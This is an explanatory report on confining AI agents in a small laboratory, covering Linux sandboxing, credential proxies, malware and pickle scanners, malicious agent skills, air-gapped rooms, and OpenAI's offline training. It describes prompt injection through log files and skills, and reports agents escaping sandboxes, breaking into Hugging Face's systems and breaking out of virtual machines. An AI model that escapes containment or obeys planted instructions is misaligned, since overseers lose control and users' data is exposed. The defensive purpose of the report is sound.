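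In one test, a user told a health app about a recent heart operation and later asked a travel app to book a flight. Without isolation, the model passed the medical details to the travel app, although nobody attacked the system. With isolation, the transfer needed the user's permission. When the user refused, the travel app had to ask for the missing booking details, which was less convenient.

Wu and colleagues compared the design with an otherwise similar system on 103 queries. The two systems gave correct answers equally often on tasks that used apps, and the design added less than 30% to the time for 75.73% of all queries. But 42 of the queries used no apps, so that figure understates the delay for somebody who relies on them. For queries that used several apps, the average time rose from about 30 seconds to 65. Running a sample of the queries cost 1.85 times as much. The tests granted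 every permission automatically, so these times don't include waiting for a person to answer permission requests. A finished product could avoid some of the delay, because the prototype used an older model and restarted every app for each query.

It is unclear whether isolation like this stops more attacks than stricter permissions do. Rashidi found five papers on isolation and six on access control, but none compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. The review is a single-author preprint and may have missed some work. The laboratory still has reason to use both, because permissions determine which of the project's files the agent may change, while isolation limits the damage if the agent finds a way around those permissions.

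### Restrictions that only tighten

Linux lets a program give up rights permanently. A launcher can use this to restrict an agent by giving up its own rights before starting the agent, which inherits the restrictions. Neither the agent nor any program it starts can remove them.

Three features of the kernel make this possible. The simplest is a setting that stops a program from gaining rights by starting a more privileged one, so the agent can't use sudo, the usual command for acting as administrator. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *no new privs*, every program the agent starts inherits the setting, which "cannot be unset".

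The second feature, seccomp, filters system calls. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that child processes keep their parent's filters. A program may add filters if the existing ones allow it. When two filters return different results, the kernel applies the stricter one, so an extra filter can't undo an earlier one. But a filter can check only the number of the call and the raw values passed with it. It can block all attempts to open files, for example, but it can't read the name of the file. The documentation says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes.

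Landlock, the third feature, can restrict access to particular folders. As Salaün explains in *Landlock* (2026), a program lists the kinds of action to restrict and any exceptions, then applies the list to itself. After that it can add restrictions but never remove any.

On the agent's machine, the launcher could allow reading and running programs in the system folder, full use of the project folder, and connections to ports 443, 8000 and 6514. It then starts the agent, which starts a Python program, which runs a shell command. If that command tries to read the researcher's login keys in her home folder, the kernel blocks it. The agent could then apply a new Landlock list that permits the home folder, but a second attempt would also fail, because the kernel allows an action only if every list permits it, and the launcher's list still doesn't.

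This protection has some gaps that the launcher's author needs to know about:

- Landlock doesn't restrict access to files that the program opened before the confinement began.
- By default the restriction covers the part of the program that requested it and whatever that part starts later. Parts already running alongside it stay free unless the launcher uses a newer option that includes them.
- Network rules go by port and ignore the address. A rule for port 443 permits that port on every machine in the world, so the laboratory still needs its firewall.
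- Some actions on files are beyond Landlock's control, including changing a file's permissions. If the agent runs under the researcher's account, it may still be able to make her notes readable to other accounts. A separate account for the agent closes this gap.

Older kernels support fewer of these restrictions. Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever the kernel supports and continue running, which makes sense for a developer whose software has to run on many computers. An agent run this way could be less confined than the researcher expects. Sandlock instead refuses to start if the kernel lacks the features it needs, which is the better choice for an agent for the same reason that a firewall should fail closed.

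The confinement ends when the programs it covers exit. To loosen it, the researcher would normally stop the agent and restart it with different rules, which at least makes the change deliberate. The launcher and its settings should be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could loosen the rules the same way.

### Credentials and network rules outside the sandbox

If the researcher puts a password or access key inside the sandbox, any program there may be able to copy it, including one the agent has just downloaded. Passwords and keys therefore belong outside the sandbox, and so do network rules, such as the firewall rules that confine the agent's machine.

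Docker also sells sandboxes for agents, which use microVMs and keep the access keys and network rules on the host. Inside the virtual machine, the agent has sudo and can install any software. Its web requests to outside services go through a proxy on the host, which applies a default-deny network policy. If the policy permits the destination, the proxy adds the access key to the request and sends it on, so the key never enters the virtual machine. An agent that turned off every protection inside the machine would still have to go through the proxy to reach outside services.

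This arrangement prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. While the sandbox is running, the agent can send any request to that service, and the proxy may add the key to it. If the key allows projects to be deleted, the agent can delete them. The researcher should create a key with only the rights the task needs, even though the agent will never see it.

Docker's documentation also lists what the sandbox still shares with the researcher's computer. By default, the agent edits her actual project folder, which may contain files that her computer runs automatically, such as build scripts. If she runs one of these files after the agent has changed it, it runs outside the sandbox with her permissions. She can keep the agent from changing her files directly by giving it a private copy of the project, then review its work before accepting it.

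Other connections need checking too. Tool servers that run on the host have the host's permissions, even when a sandboxed agent uses them. The default list of permitted websites includes some very broad entries. Sandboxes may also share a folder of "skills" (instructions and scripts for agents), so one agent could alter a script that another later runs. The documentation describes this folder as read-only by default in one place and writable by default in another, so a user should check the setting before relying on it.

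Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes architecture separates the parts further, on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent cannot connect directly to the server that manages the cluster of machines. It sends its requests to a gateway, which checks the tool, the details of the request and the person behind it. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and carry out the requests it approves. Code the agent writes runs in another sandbox with no credentials or outside network access, and the system deletes that sandbox after the session.

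In one of the paper's examples, someone has planted an instruction in a log file for any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout program. One agent reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent, marked as quoted material. If the second agent requests the shutdown anyway, the gateway blocks the request because its rules forbid reducing a program to zero copies. If somebody has set up the gateway wrongly, the server that manages the cluster will still block the request, because it has its own copy of the rule. The duplication is deliberate, much like the repeated firewall rules that Scarfone and Hoffman suggest.

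The case for the architecture rests on reasoning, and the paper reports no measurements of attacks stopped or time added. The architecture also leaves some risks. The agent must connect to its model, so if an outside company runs the model, any confidential text the agent reads may go to that company. The laboratory avoids this by running its own model. The rules may also permit an action that isn't sensible, so a person must approve the riskier actions.

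Rashidi mentions a study of a similar check, in which applying a strict policy before each tool call reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. The result assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the checking software.

### What two commercial systems lacked

Commercial agent systems don't always have these protections. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary ones: an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in software projects on GitHub, and a platform on which customers build their own agents. Both systems ran code in containers, and the testers were able to run their own commands inside both. The controls around each container determined what they could reach from there.

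The bug-fixing assistant's container could connect to outside machines and read internal storage that held copies of other customers' projects. The agent-building platform did not limit outgoing traffic and filtered very few system calls. Its containers held certificates and internal system information that the agents didn't need. Data also remained in storage between sessions, so one user might have been able to see another's files. A product description could have called either system "containerised", but a customer would have learned very little from that about how well it was confined.

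The developers of the bug-fixing assistant relied partly on a list of permitted commands, but some of those commands could do much more than the developers realised. They also treated a user's request for help with a bug report as consent to anything the agent then did. Eykholt and colleagues reject that reasoning because a report can contain instructions that a person reading it on the website doesn't see and so can't meaningfully approve.

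Two systems are too few to show how common these faults are, and both may have changed since 2025. The remedies are mostly familiar: accounts with few rights, system call filters, mandatory access control, limits on outgoing traffic, and containers with nothing unnecessary inside. But more detailed rules are easier to get wrong. In OpenClaw, Eykholt and colleagues found permission lists at several levels, with complicated rules about which one takes priority. A user could easily weaken the protection by mistake, and an automatic check might not detect it, because the settings would be valid even though they weren't what the user meant.

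The companies' monitoring didn't make up for the missing controls. It had worked for earlier applications and treated traffic from outside addresses as the main sign of trouble. The agents' actions came from trusted internal services, so the monitoring didn't flag them.

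## How does malware detection work, and what does it miss?

Rule 4 on the laboratory's firewall blocks a connection whether or not the program behind it is malicious. Endpoint protection is harder to get right because it has to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. It misses some malware and flags some harmless files, and these false alarms are a common reason for switching it off.

### Six ways to recognise malware

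Suppose the researcher downloads a small program that converts old data files. The endpoint protection on her workstation can check it in six ways. Most products combine several of them and start with the fastest.

The fastest check compares hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents, and two different files practically never have the same hash. The scanner calculates the program's hash and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. A match is almost certainly correct, but changing one byte of a file changes its hash completely, so this check misses copies that have been altered even slightly. The check takes about as long as reading the file, which is negligible for a small program but a minute for a 30 GB file of model weights read at 500 MB per second.

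Byte patterns can still detect malware after some changes to the file. An analyst finds a sequence of bytes that appears in one family of malware and in little else, and the scanner searches each file for it. YARA is a widely used tool for writing such patterns. One pattern can catch hundreds of altered copies if they all keep the sequence, but it misses new families and malware that stays compressed or encrypted until it runs. Searching for thousands of patterns takes longer than looking up one hash, although the user seldom notices with ordinary files. Hashes and byte patterns are both called signatures.

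Scanners use heuristic rules to detect malware that has no signature yet. The scanner adds up points for suspicious features, such as hidden code or a setting that launches the program when the computer starts, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. This catches new malware that resembles older malware, but it also flags harmless programs with the same features, including some installers and remote-control tools. Scans take longer when the scanner examines each file more closely.

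The scanner can also run the file in a sandbox or simulated computer and record what it does. A compressed program has to unpack itself to run, so this method can expose malware that looks harmless on disk. It misses a program that does nothing suspicious during the test, perhaps because it is waiting for a certain date. This is the slowest check and can take minutes, so products tend to run it only on doubtful files.

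If the program passes all these checks, the endpoint protection can still watch it as it runs. A program that encrypts hundreds of documents in a minute is probably ransomware, for example, even if its file looked harmless. The product then stops the program and tries to reverse the changes. The weakness is that the malware is already running by then. AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), which covers 15 products and 401 malware samples, reports an average of 24 seconds to deal with a sample. The quickest product averaged 0.025 seconds. Reversing the changes can restore an encrypted document, but it can't undo the theft of a file that has already been copied elsewhere. This method also struggles with attackers who work through the computer's own trusted tools, because administrators use the same tools every day. It also constantly uses a little of the machine's processing power.

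The sixth method uses a classifier, like the text filters described earlier but trained on harmful and harmless files. It can catch new malware by detecting combinations of features that nobody wrote a rule for. Like those filters, it does worse on unfamiliar material, and an administrator may not be able to tell why it flagged a file. Training takes most of the computing, so checking one file is usually quick.

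AV-Comparatives' *Performance Test April 2026* (2026) measures how much complete security products slow a computer. The Austrian testing laboratory installed 20 consumer products in turn on a cheap Windows computer and ran a standard set of office tasks. The computer scored 100 with no security software and between 86.6 and 97.4 with it. Four products were rated "mediocre" the first time the computer copied a set of files but "very fast" on later runs, probably because they skip files they have already scanned. An agent that writes new files all day would benefit less from that shortcut than an office worker who keeps opening the same documents.

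### Why no detector can be perfect

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) showed that some mistakes are unavoidable. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. His argument starts by assuming a perfect detector, D, which always reports correctly whether a program is a virus.

1. Write a new program, P, that contains D and begins by running D on P itself.
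2. If D reports that P is a virus, P stops and infects nothing. P is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
3. If D reports that P is not a virus, P infects other programs. P is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

D is wrong about P either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. *Cure of Computer Viruses* describes the same program under the name "contradictory-virus".

The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. A detector could still catch every virus, for example by flagging every file. P defeats one particular detector, and another might classify it correctly. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) also describes a later, stronger result, that undetectable viruses exist. Such a virus can take so many forms that no detector can recognise all of them without also flagging something harmless.

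Neither result establishes how many mistakes a scanner will make on the files people actually have. An allowlist of programs avoids the problem, because it's easy to check whether a program is on a list. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and if an agent writes new programs all day, the list would keep blocking them.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malware is rare enough. Suppose an organisation scans 1,000,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, and the scanner flags 99% of the malicious files and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

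| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless files | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The scanner raises about 1,099 alarms, of which 99, or about 9%, are real. False alarms outnumber real ones because the scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of a very large number of harmless files. A higher detection rate would barely help, because the scanner misses only one malicious file. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

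If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the organisation spends about 183 hours on alarms, including 167 on harmless files. The chance that the first ten alarms are all false is about 39%, so many administrators would see ten false alarms before a real one. The scanner may also have blocked programs that people needed for work. An administrator could understandably conclude that the scanner is useless and switch it off.

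Turning the scanner off would be a mistake in this example. An alarm raises a file's chance of being malicious from one in 10,000 to about one in 11, which is high enough to be well worth ten minutes. With the scanner off, 100 malicious files get through instead of one. If most of the false alarms come from one program or folder, excluding only that program or folder from scans would remove the nuisance and keep most of the protection.

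### What independent tests found

The best consumer products do far better than the scanner in the example, at least on common software. *The best security solutions for Windows 11* (Selinger, 2026) reports a test in which the German laboratory AV-TEST copied more than 1.5 million harmless applications to computers running 14 products. Thirteen products each wrongly flagged only one or two applications. At that rate, the million files in the example would produce about one false alarm, and nearly 99% of alarms would be real. The remaining product raised 15 false alarms and blocked two applications. Eight of the 14 products caught every malware sample.

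A research laboratory shouldn't expect so few false alarms. AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows* explains that the harmless files come from an archive of known software the testers have built up over 15 years. They remove doubtful cases, such as remote administration and password recovery programs, so that every false alarm they count is a clear error. This is a fair way to compare products, but the archive can't include a script that the agent has just written, and an administrator may well use the kinds of tools that the testers leave out.

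AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) better shows how the methods work together. The testers tried 20 products on 10,000 malware samples in March 2026. Each product scanned the samples offline and then online. With the products still online, the testers ran any samples the scans had missed and counted a miss unless the product prevented or reversed every change the malware made.

| | Detected by scanning, offline | Detected by scanning, online | Stopped in the end | False alarms |
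|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 products | 91.2% | 96.8% | 99.79% | 14 |
| Lowest | 56.1% | 88.2% | 99.09% | 2 |
| Highest | 98.6% | 99.1% | 99.98% | 54 |
| Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows | 89.2% | 98.1% | 99.93% | 3 |

On average, online scanning missed 3.2% of the samples, but only 0.21% of all samples got past the products entirely. The products stopped about 93% of the malware that scanning had missed after it started running. An administrator who turned off only the behaviour monitoring, because it slows the machine down, would lose much of that protection.

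The final figures are probably somewhat better than a user would get against brand-new malware. The testers stopped collecting samples at the start of February and updated the products in March, so vendors had about a month to write signatures. But the testers also dropped some samples that every product had detected, which made the test harder.

A vendor can also raise its detection rate by loosening its rules and accepting more false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) calls a high score achieved in this way "effortless". Comparisons between products should therefore include both detection rates and false alarms. A product can do badly on both, as Panda did with the most false alarms and the lowest offline detection rate.

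All these tests used consumer products on Windows 11, so their results apply more to the researcher's workstation than to the Linux machine that runs the agent. Tests of business products use longer attacks with several steps. PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026), a press release about AV-Comparatives' September 2026 test of this kind, reports that 11 of 14 products passed.

### Model files that run code

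The laboratory's largest downloads are model files. Some formats contain instructions that the computer carries out when it loads the model, although most people think of these files as data.

The best-known of these formats is pickle, which the programming language Python uses to save almost any kind of object. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python follows them when the researcher loads a model from the file. Some instructions create numbers and tables, and others import and call functions from software installed on the computer. Ordinary models need these calls to rebuild their more complicated parts, but an attacker can use them to run commands. The commands run with the researcher's permissions as the model loads, before she has used it.

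Safetensors and GGUF files contain only data in a fixed layout, and the formats provide no way to call a function. A flaw in the program that reads such a file could still cause trouble.

Pickle files are still common on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created there between July 2025 and June 2026, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). *PickleBall* (2025), an earlier study of the site, found that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising even though safer formats existed, and that developers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it. The researcher therefore has to check which file her program loads.

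Hugging Face scans pickle files and labels them, but the labels are hard to act on. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, 5,840 were labeled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a standard Python function for a legitimate purpose. An attack could use the same function, and a scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish the two uses. This doesn't show that the label is always wrong, since malicious files may rarely become popular enough to enter such a sample. Another 685 pickle files had no scan result, so a file without a warning may simply not have been scanned.

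Qin and colleagues also tested three existing scanners on harmless model files, and each had a different weakness:

- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 files, or about 25%.
- Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless files it managed to scan, because its allowlist permits only a few basic functions.
- ModelScan flagged about 4%, but it failed to finish scanning roughly 30% of the files in the test.

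If PickleScan's rate held for all 9,544 files, and nearly all of them were harmless, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms.

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, and passes the relevant steps to a language model, which judges what the file uses each function for. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught all the malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 files, which a small team could check. The result needs independent confirmation, because the same team built the scanner and the test collection. The language model also reads material that an attacker may have written, so it could have some of the weaknesses of the text filters described earlier.

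A restricted loader prevents attacks instead of detecting them, by letting a pickle file call only the functions on an allowlist and rejecting any file that calls others. It also rejects some harmless models. Qin and colleagues note that the PickleBall loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models, about 20%, in its developers' own evaluation. A user whose file is rejected will be tempted to switch to the ordinary loader, which removes the protection for that file.

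The laboratory can avoid most of this by choosing Safetensors or GGUF whenever a model is available in either format. If there is only a pickle file and the restricted loader rejects it, the researcher can load it in a sandbox with no network connection or credentials. A safe format protects her only from code in the weights file. The repository may contain separate programs that she has to run, and somebody may have altered the weights so that the model gives bad answers. A malware scanner won't find altered weights, because they are only numbers, but comparing the file's hash with the one the developer published would reveal the change.

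### Harmful instructions in plain text

Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that agents use. People share them on public sites, much as they share apps, and some are malicious.

If a malicious skill contains a script that installs known malware, an ordinary scanner may well catch it. But the harmful part may be a sentence, such as an instruction to send the user's notes to an outside address whenever the agent finishes a task. The agent reads that sentence and carries it out with its own legitimate tools, so the computer never runs it as a program.

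Each detection method has trouble with a harmful instruction written in ordinary language. A hash identifies only an exact copy, and byte patterns fail because an attacker can word the same request in countless ways. Heuristic rules for programs don't apply, because the text isn't a program. In a test environment, the text does nothing unless an agent reads it, and the agent may behave differently the next time. On the live machine, endpoint protection detects only a familiar program reading files and sending a message, which agents do routinely. Even a person couldn't always judge the instruction by itself, because whether it is harmful depends on what the user wanted. For example, a skill for making backups may legitimately include an instruction to copy files to another machine.

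*MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many scanners, found only 21.6% of the malicious skills and raised four false alarms. A scanner for agents from the security company Snyk found 28.7% and raised 82 false alarms. But VirusTotal found 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills in the collection that came from real public sites. Most of those skills led the user to ordinary malware, usually by presenting it as something the skill needed, and two accounts had published 81% of them. A conventional scanner can therefore do well against today's attacks but miss most of what attackers could do, and its detection rate may fall if they change their methods.

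Scanners built for skills catch more, but they often flag many harmless skills too. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. A scanner from the network company Cisco found 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. YARA patterns also found 73 but flagged 49 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner did worse on both counts with a language model added, finding 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 harmless ones.

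*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reported almost the opposite result for Cisco's scanner, which found only 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of the 13 harmless ones. The two studies used different samples, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* set its own threshold for how many alerts counted as a detection. A buyer can learn very little from a detection rate without knowing the sample and threshold behind it.

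The scanners also disagree with each other. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five of them on 27,111 skills from one public site. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, nearly a third. For 6,032 of those, only one scanner raised an alarm.

Malicious skills seem to be much rarer than that. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 among 98,380 skills, or about one in 627. The researchers may have missed others, but the figure is enough to do the same calculation as for the million files. The table shows what each scanner would produce on a collection of that size if it performed as it did in its test.

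| Scanner and test | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, all skills in *MalSkillBench* | 34 | 98 | 26% |
| Snyk, all skills in *MalSkillBench* | 45 | about 2,000 | 2% |
| Cisco, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 143 | about 54,000 | 0.3% |
| YARA patterns, in *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 143 | about 80,000 | 0.2% |

These are rough estimates, especially the last two rows, which are based on only 60 harmless skills that may have been unusually hard to classify. Still, nobody could investigate 54,000 alarms to find 143 malicious skills. VirusTotal would raise a manageable number of alarms, but it would miss 123 of the 157 malicious skills.

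*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a better method, which picks out a few suspicious passages in a skill and judges those instead of the whole text. It found 109 of 131 confirmed malicious skills, compared with 81 for the whole-text method. Of the 50 that only the new method found, 45 belonged to a class of disguised skills. But 81 and 50 add up to 131, so the sample contains only skills that at least one of the two methods found. The figures leave out any that both missed, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

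The laboratory needs very few skills, so it doesn't need a scanner that can handle 98,380 of them. The researcher can read each skill before installing it and keep it in a folder the agent can't change. If she overlooks something, the limits on the agent's files and connections will still apply.

### Scanners on disconnected machines

When the laboratory unplugs its outside line, its scanners can no longer check unfamiliar files against the vendor's servers or receive new signatures.

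AV-Comparatives' malware test measured the first loss. On average, scanning missed 8.8% of samples offline, compared with 3.2% online. The effect varied widely between products. ESET's detection rate fell only from 96.7% to 96.4% offline, while Panda's fell from 88.2% to 56.1%. AV-Comparatives also warns that false alarms can increase offline, because the scanner can't check the vendor's list of known harmless files. The test didn't measure how well offline products stop malware once it is running, because the testers restored the connection for that stage.

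Missing updates would reduce detection further. The products in the March offline test had up-to-date signatures and had only just lost their connection. A machine last updated in January would have had none of the signatures that vendors wrote for February's malware. Hash lists go out of date fastest, because they cover only files already identified. Heuristic rules and behaviour monitoring should stay effective longer, since new malware often acts like old malware, but the test can't show how much longer.

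An out-of-date scanner can still report that it found nothing, and that message may look the same as it did when the scanner was up to date. The administrator should check the date of the signatures before relying on a clean scan in the locked room. If the signatures are old, somebody has to bring in new ones by hand.

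## Does an isolated room make internal protections unnecessary?

Room-level isolation combines an air gap with physical control over who and what enters the room. An attacker on the internet has no connection to the file store or the workstation, but internal protections are still needed. Isolation affects only what has to cross the room's boundary, and a system in use needs software, data, repairs and staff, which all come in through the door. For example, an administrator who updates malware signatures by hand has to carry in a disk, which may also hold other things.

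### Building the room

Governments have long experience with such rooms. In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) sets the rules for places where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts these rules to AI data centres. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

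The room's walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, which ducts and pipes must not break. The rules prohibit windows unless a safety code requires them, and those must not open. The barrier also muffles speech, and it blocks radio signals because computers give off faint ones that an eavesdropper could pick up. Special power equipment stops anyone from learning about the work by measuring the electricity supply. Sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material may be in the open, and fifteen if staff have locked it in approved containers.

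People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, which stops a stranger from following someone with a pass into the room. Two authorised people must be present at all times. An escort must stay with anyone who lacks the highest clearance, including a repair technician, and record what they do. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone, and staff remove or disable the wireless parts of the equipment itself.

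The network has no connection to any outside network, but it can extend beyond a single room. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted lines between sites that all meet the same rules. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. But they list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance line against a determined state.

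Incoming data first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Software there screens it for poisoned training data and text written to manipulate a model, as well as for ordinary malware, and a person reviews what the software quarantines. Thiergart and colleagues admit that reliably detecting such content is an unsolved research problem, which fits the poor results of the skill scanners described earlier.

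A small laboratory can copy the main idea with a spare laptop outside the room:

1. The researcher downloads the file to the laptop, compares its hash with the one the developer published and scans it with an up-to-date scanner.
2. The administrator checks what she has asked for and copies the file to a disk that the laboratory uses for nothing else.
3. Inside the room, she opens the file in a sandbox that has no credentials and can't reach the file store.
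4. The disk stays in the room, or the administrator destroys it.

The last step is there because a disk that goes back and forth can carry data out as easily as it carries software in.

The laboratory's room has another weakness, because it is isolated only some of the time. Suppose a malicious program on the agent's machine copies research data into a hidden folder during a sensitive project. Nothing leaves while the outside line is unplugged, but when the project ends and the administrator plugs the line back in, the program tries to send the folder. The firewall rule that blocks everything not on the agent's allowlist would still stop it. If somebody had deleted that rule because the room seemed safe without it, the air gap would only have delayed the theft by a few weeks.

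### How much isolation is enough?

The answer depends on the attacker. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorts hacking operations into five categories by their resources and skill, drawing on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each of its five security levels matches one category of attacker:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
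|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets, with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A laboratory of a few people can't defend itself against such an attacker and seldom needs to.

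RAND's security levels cover only the theft of model weights, not tampering. They also exclude models that anyone can download, since guarding one copy of a public file would achieve nothing. A company could therefore meet a high level and still know little about how well its systems confine an AI agent. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to that threat for a later version.

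RAND also assumed that companies need to keep their best models online for customers, which limits how far they can isolate those models. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a company that uses its models mostly for internal research. Such a company would have few outside users, so it could realistically do without an outside connection.

Even at this level of isolation, Thiergart and colleagues add strict protections inside the air gap. The weights sit in a separate part of the network, the Weight Enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run, so staff can't write and try out code there. When an AI model designs and runs experiments, they take place outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. These measures apply segmentation, an allowlist and least privilege in a facility that already has guards, interlocking doors and no internet. The facility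 is far better isolated than the laboratory's room, and its designers still didn't consider isolation a substitute for internal protections.

One of these protections is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave, which holds even if an attacker defeats all the software. Suppose the limit is one megabit per second:

| Data leaving the enclave | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a very large model | 2 TB | About 185 days |
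| Weights of a small model | 30 GB | About 2.8 days |
| Research notes | 1 MB | 8 seconds |

Stealing the largest model would take about six months, which gives monitoring staff plenty of time to notice, but the research notes would be taken before anyone noticed. Thiergart and colleagues note that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that people need, and they propose other controls where that isn't so. The laboratory's notes are worth more than its copy of a public model, so a speed limit would be nearly useless there, and permissions on the notes would protect them much better.

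Thiergart and colleagues concede that the enclaves may also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as companies sometimes do. Such training requires moving huge amounts of data between sites, and under the draft, any transfer above the speed limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

### OpenAI's training without the internet

OpenAI built something less strict for its most capable models, called frontier models, after two incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access from an environment that OpenAI had intended to keep offline. The company then paused frontier training, resumed it on 1 October and published an account of its safeguards on 23 October.

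OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the containment as three layers. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges. Virtual machines separate the work from the physical computer. Outer network and cloud controls cut the whole group of machines off from the internet.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages to train models that will later browse the web for customers. An agent in training has a browser, coding tools and programs for operating a computer, but the browser shows it saved pages. It may communicate only with authorised agents. If it sends a message through a form on a saved page, nobody outside receives it.

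Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July OpenAI cut back the connections through which its models might reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. This design is therefore not an air gap, which has no cable or radio link to the outside that a wrong setting could open. Software decides what may use the remaining connections in OpenAI's data centres, and an error in that software or its settings can let a model out, as happened in September.

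OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack the design. Business Standard reports that they found flaws in almost every remaining service, each giving them limited internet access. They also broke out of virtual machines. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and tightened the network rules. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company adds that the agents found no route to the internet they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. That is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own assessment, and Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs.

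OpenAI trains offline because it can't yet rely on its other safeguards. A model's behaviour is less certain during training than after it, so the company depends more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring at that stage. It also concluded from the July incident that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. It plans to keep internet access off until its other safeguards improve enough to justify wider access, though it hasn't said what improvement would be enough.

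The main objection to removing the connections altogether is the practical burden. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that research groups would have to work inside the data centres, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He doubted that the added security would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, also quoted by UNN, says that training runs need many different resources and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the environments.

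Adler makes a good objection to a true air gap. It is weaker against OpenAI's design, which lets researchers work from elsewhere, but the company's agents found flaws in the connections that make this possible. His point about acting alone may also weaken if others do the same. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newer models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

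Models may also not learn as well from a stored copy of the web as from live sites. Live sites change, respond to input and sometimes break, and a saved copy does little of this, although OpenAI also uses simulated sites. UNN reports that nobody yet knows how the results will compare. The laboratory has an easier choice than OpenAI because its model is already trained and its researcher works in the next room, so she can create a real air gap just by unplugging a cable.

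### What still crosses the boundary

An air gap removes network traffic, but people still carry data and software into the room, and some is already on the equipment when it arrives.

| What crosses | What could go wrong | What helps inside the room |
|---|---|---|
| Updates and new software | A supplier's file contains malware or a planted instruction | A sandbox, and endpoint protection with recent signatures |
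| Removable media | Malware comes in, or research data goes out | A scan on arrival, and limits on which accounts may use disks |
| Maintenance | A technician's laptop is infected | An internal firewall, and a temporary account with few rights |
| Staff | Somebody steals data, shares a password or makes a mistake | Least privilege, and records on a separate machine |
| Supply chain | A chip or its built-in software has a hidden function | Very little |
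| Shared hardware | Programs that should be separate exchange messages | Separate physical machines |

Bringing updates into the room on disks is a risk, but so is refusing them. A machine without updates keeps its known flaws, and anything that gets into the room can exploit them. The laboratory has to choose between bringing in disks often and running old software, and internal protections make either choice safer.

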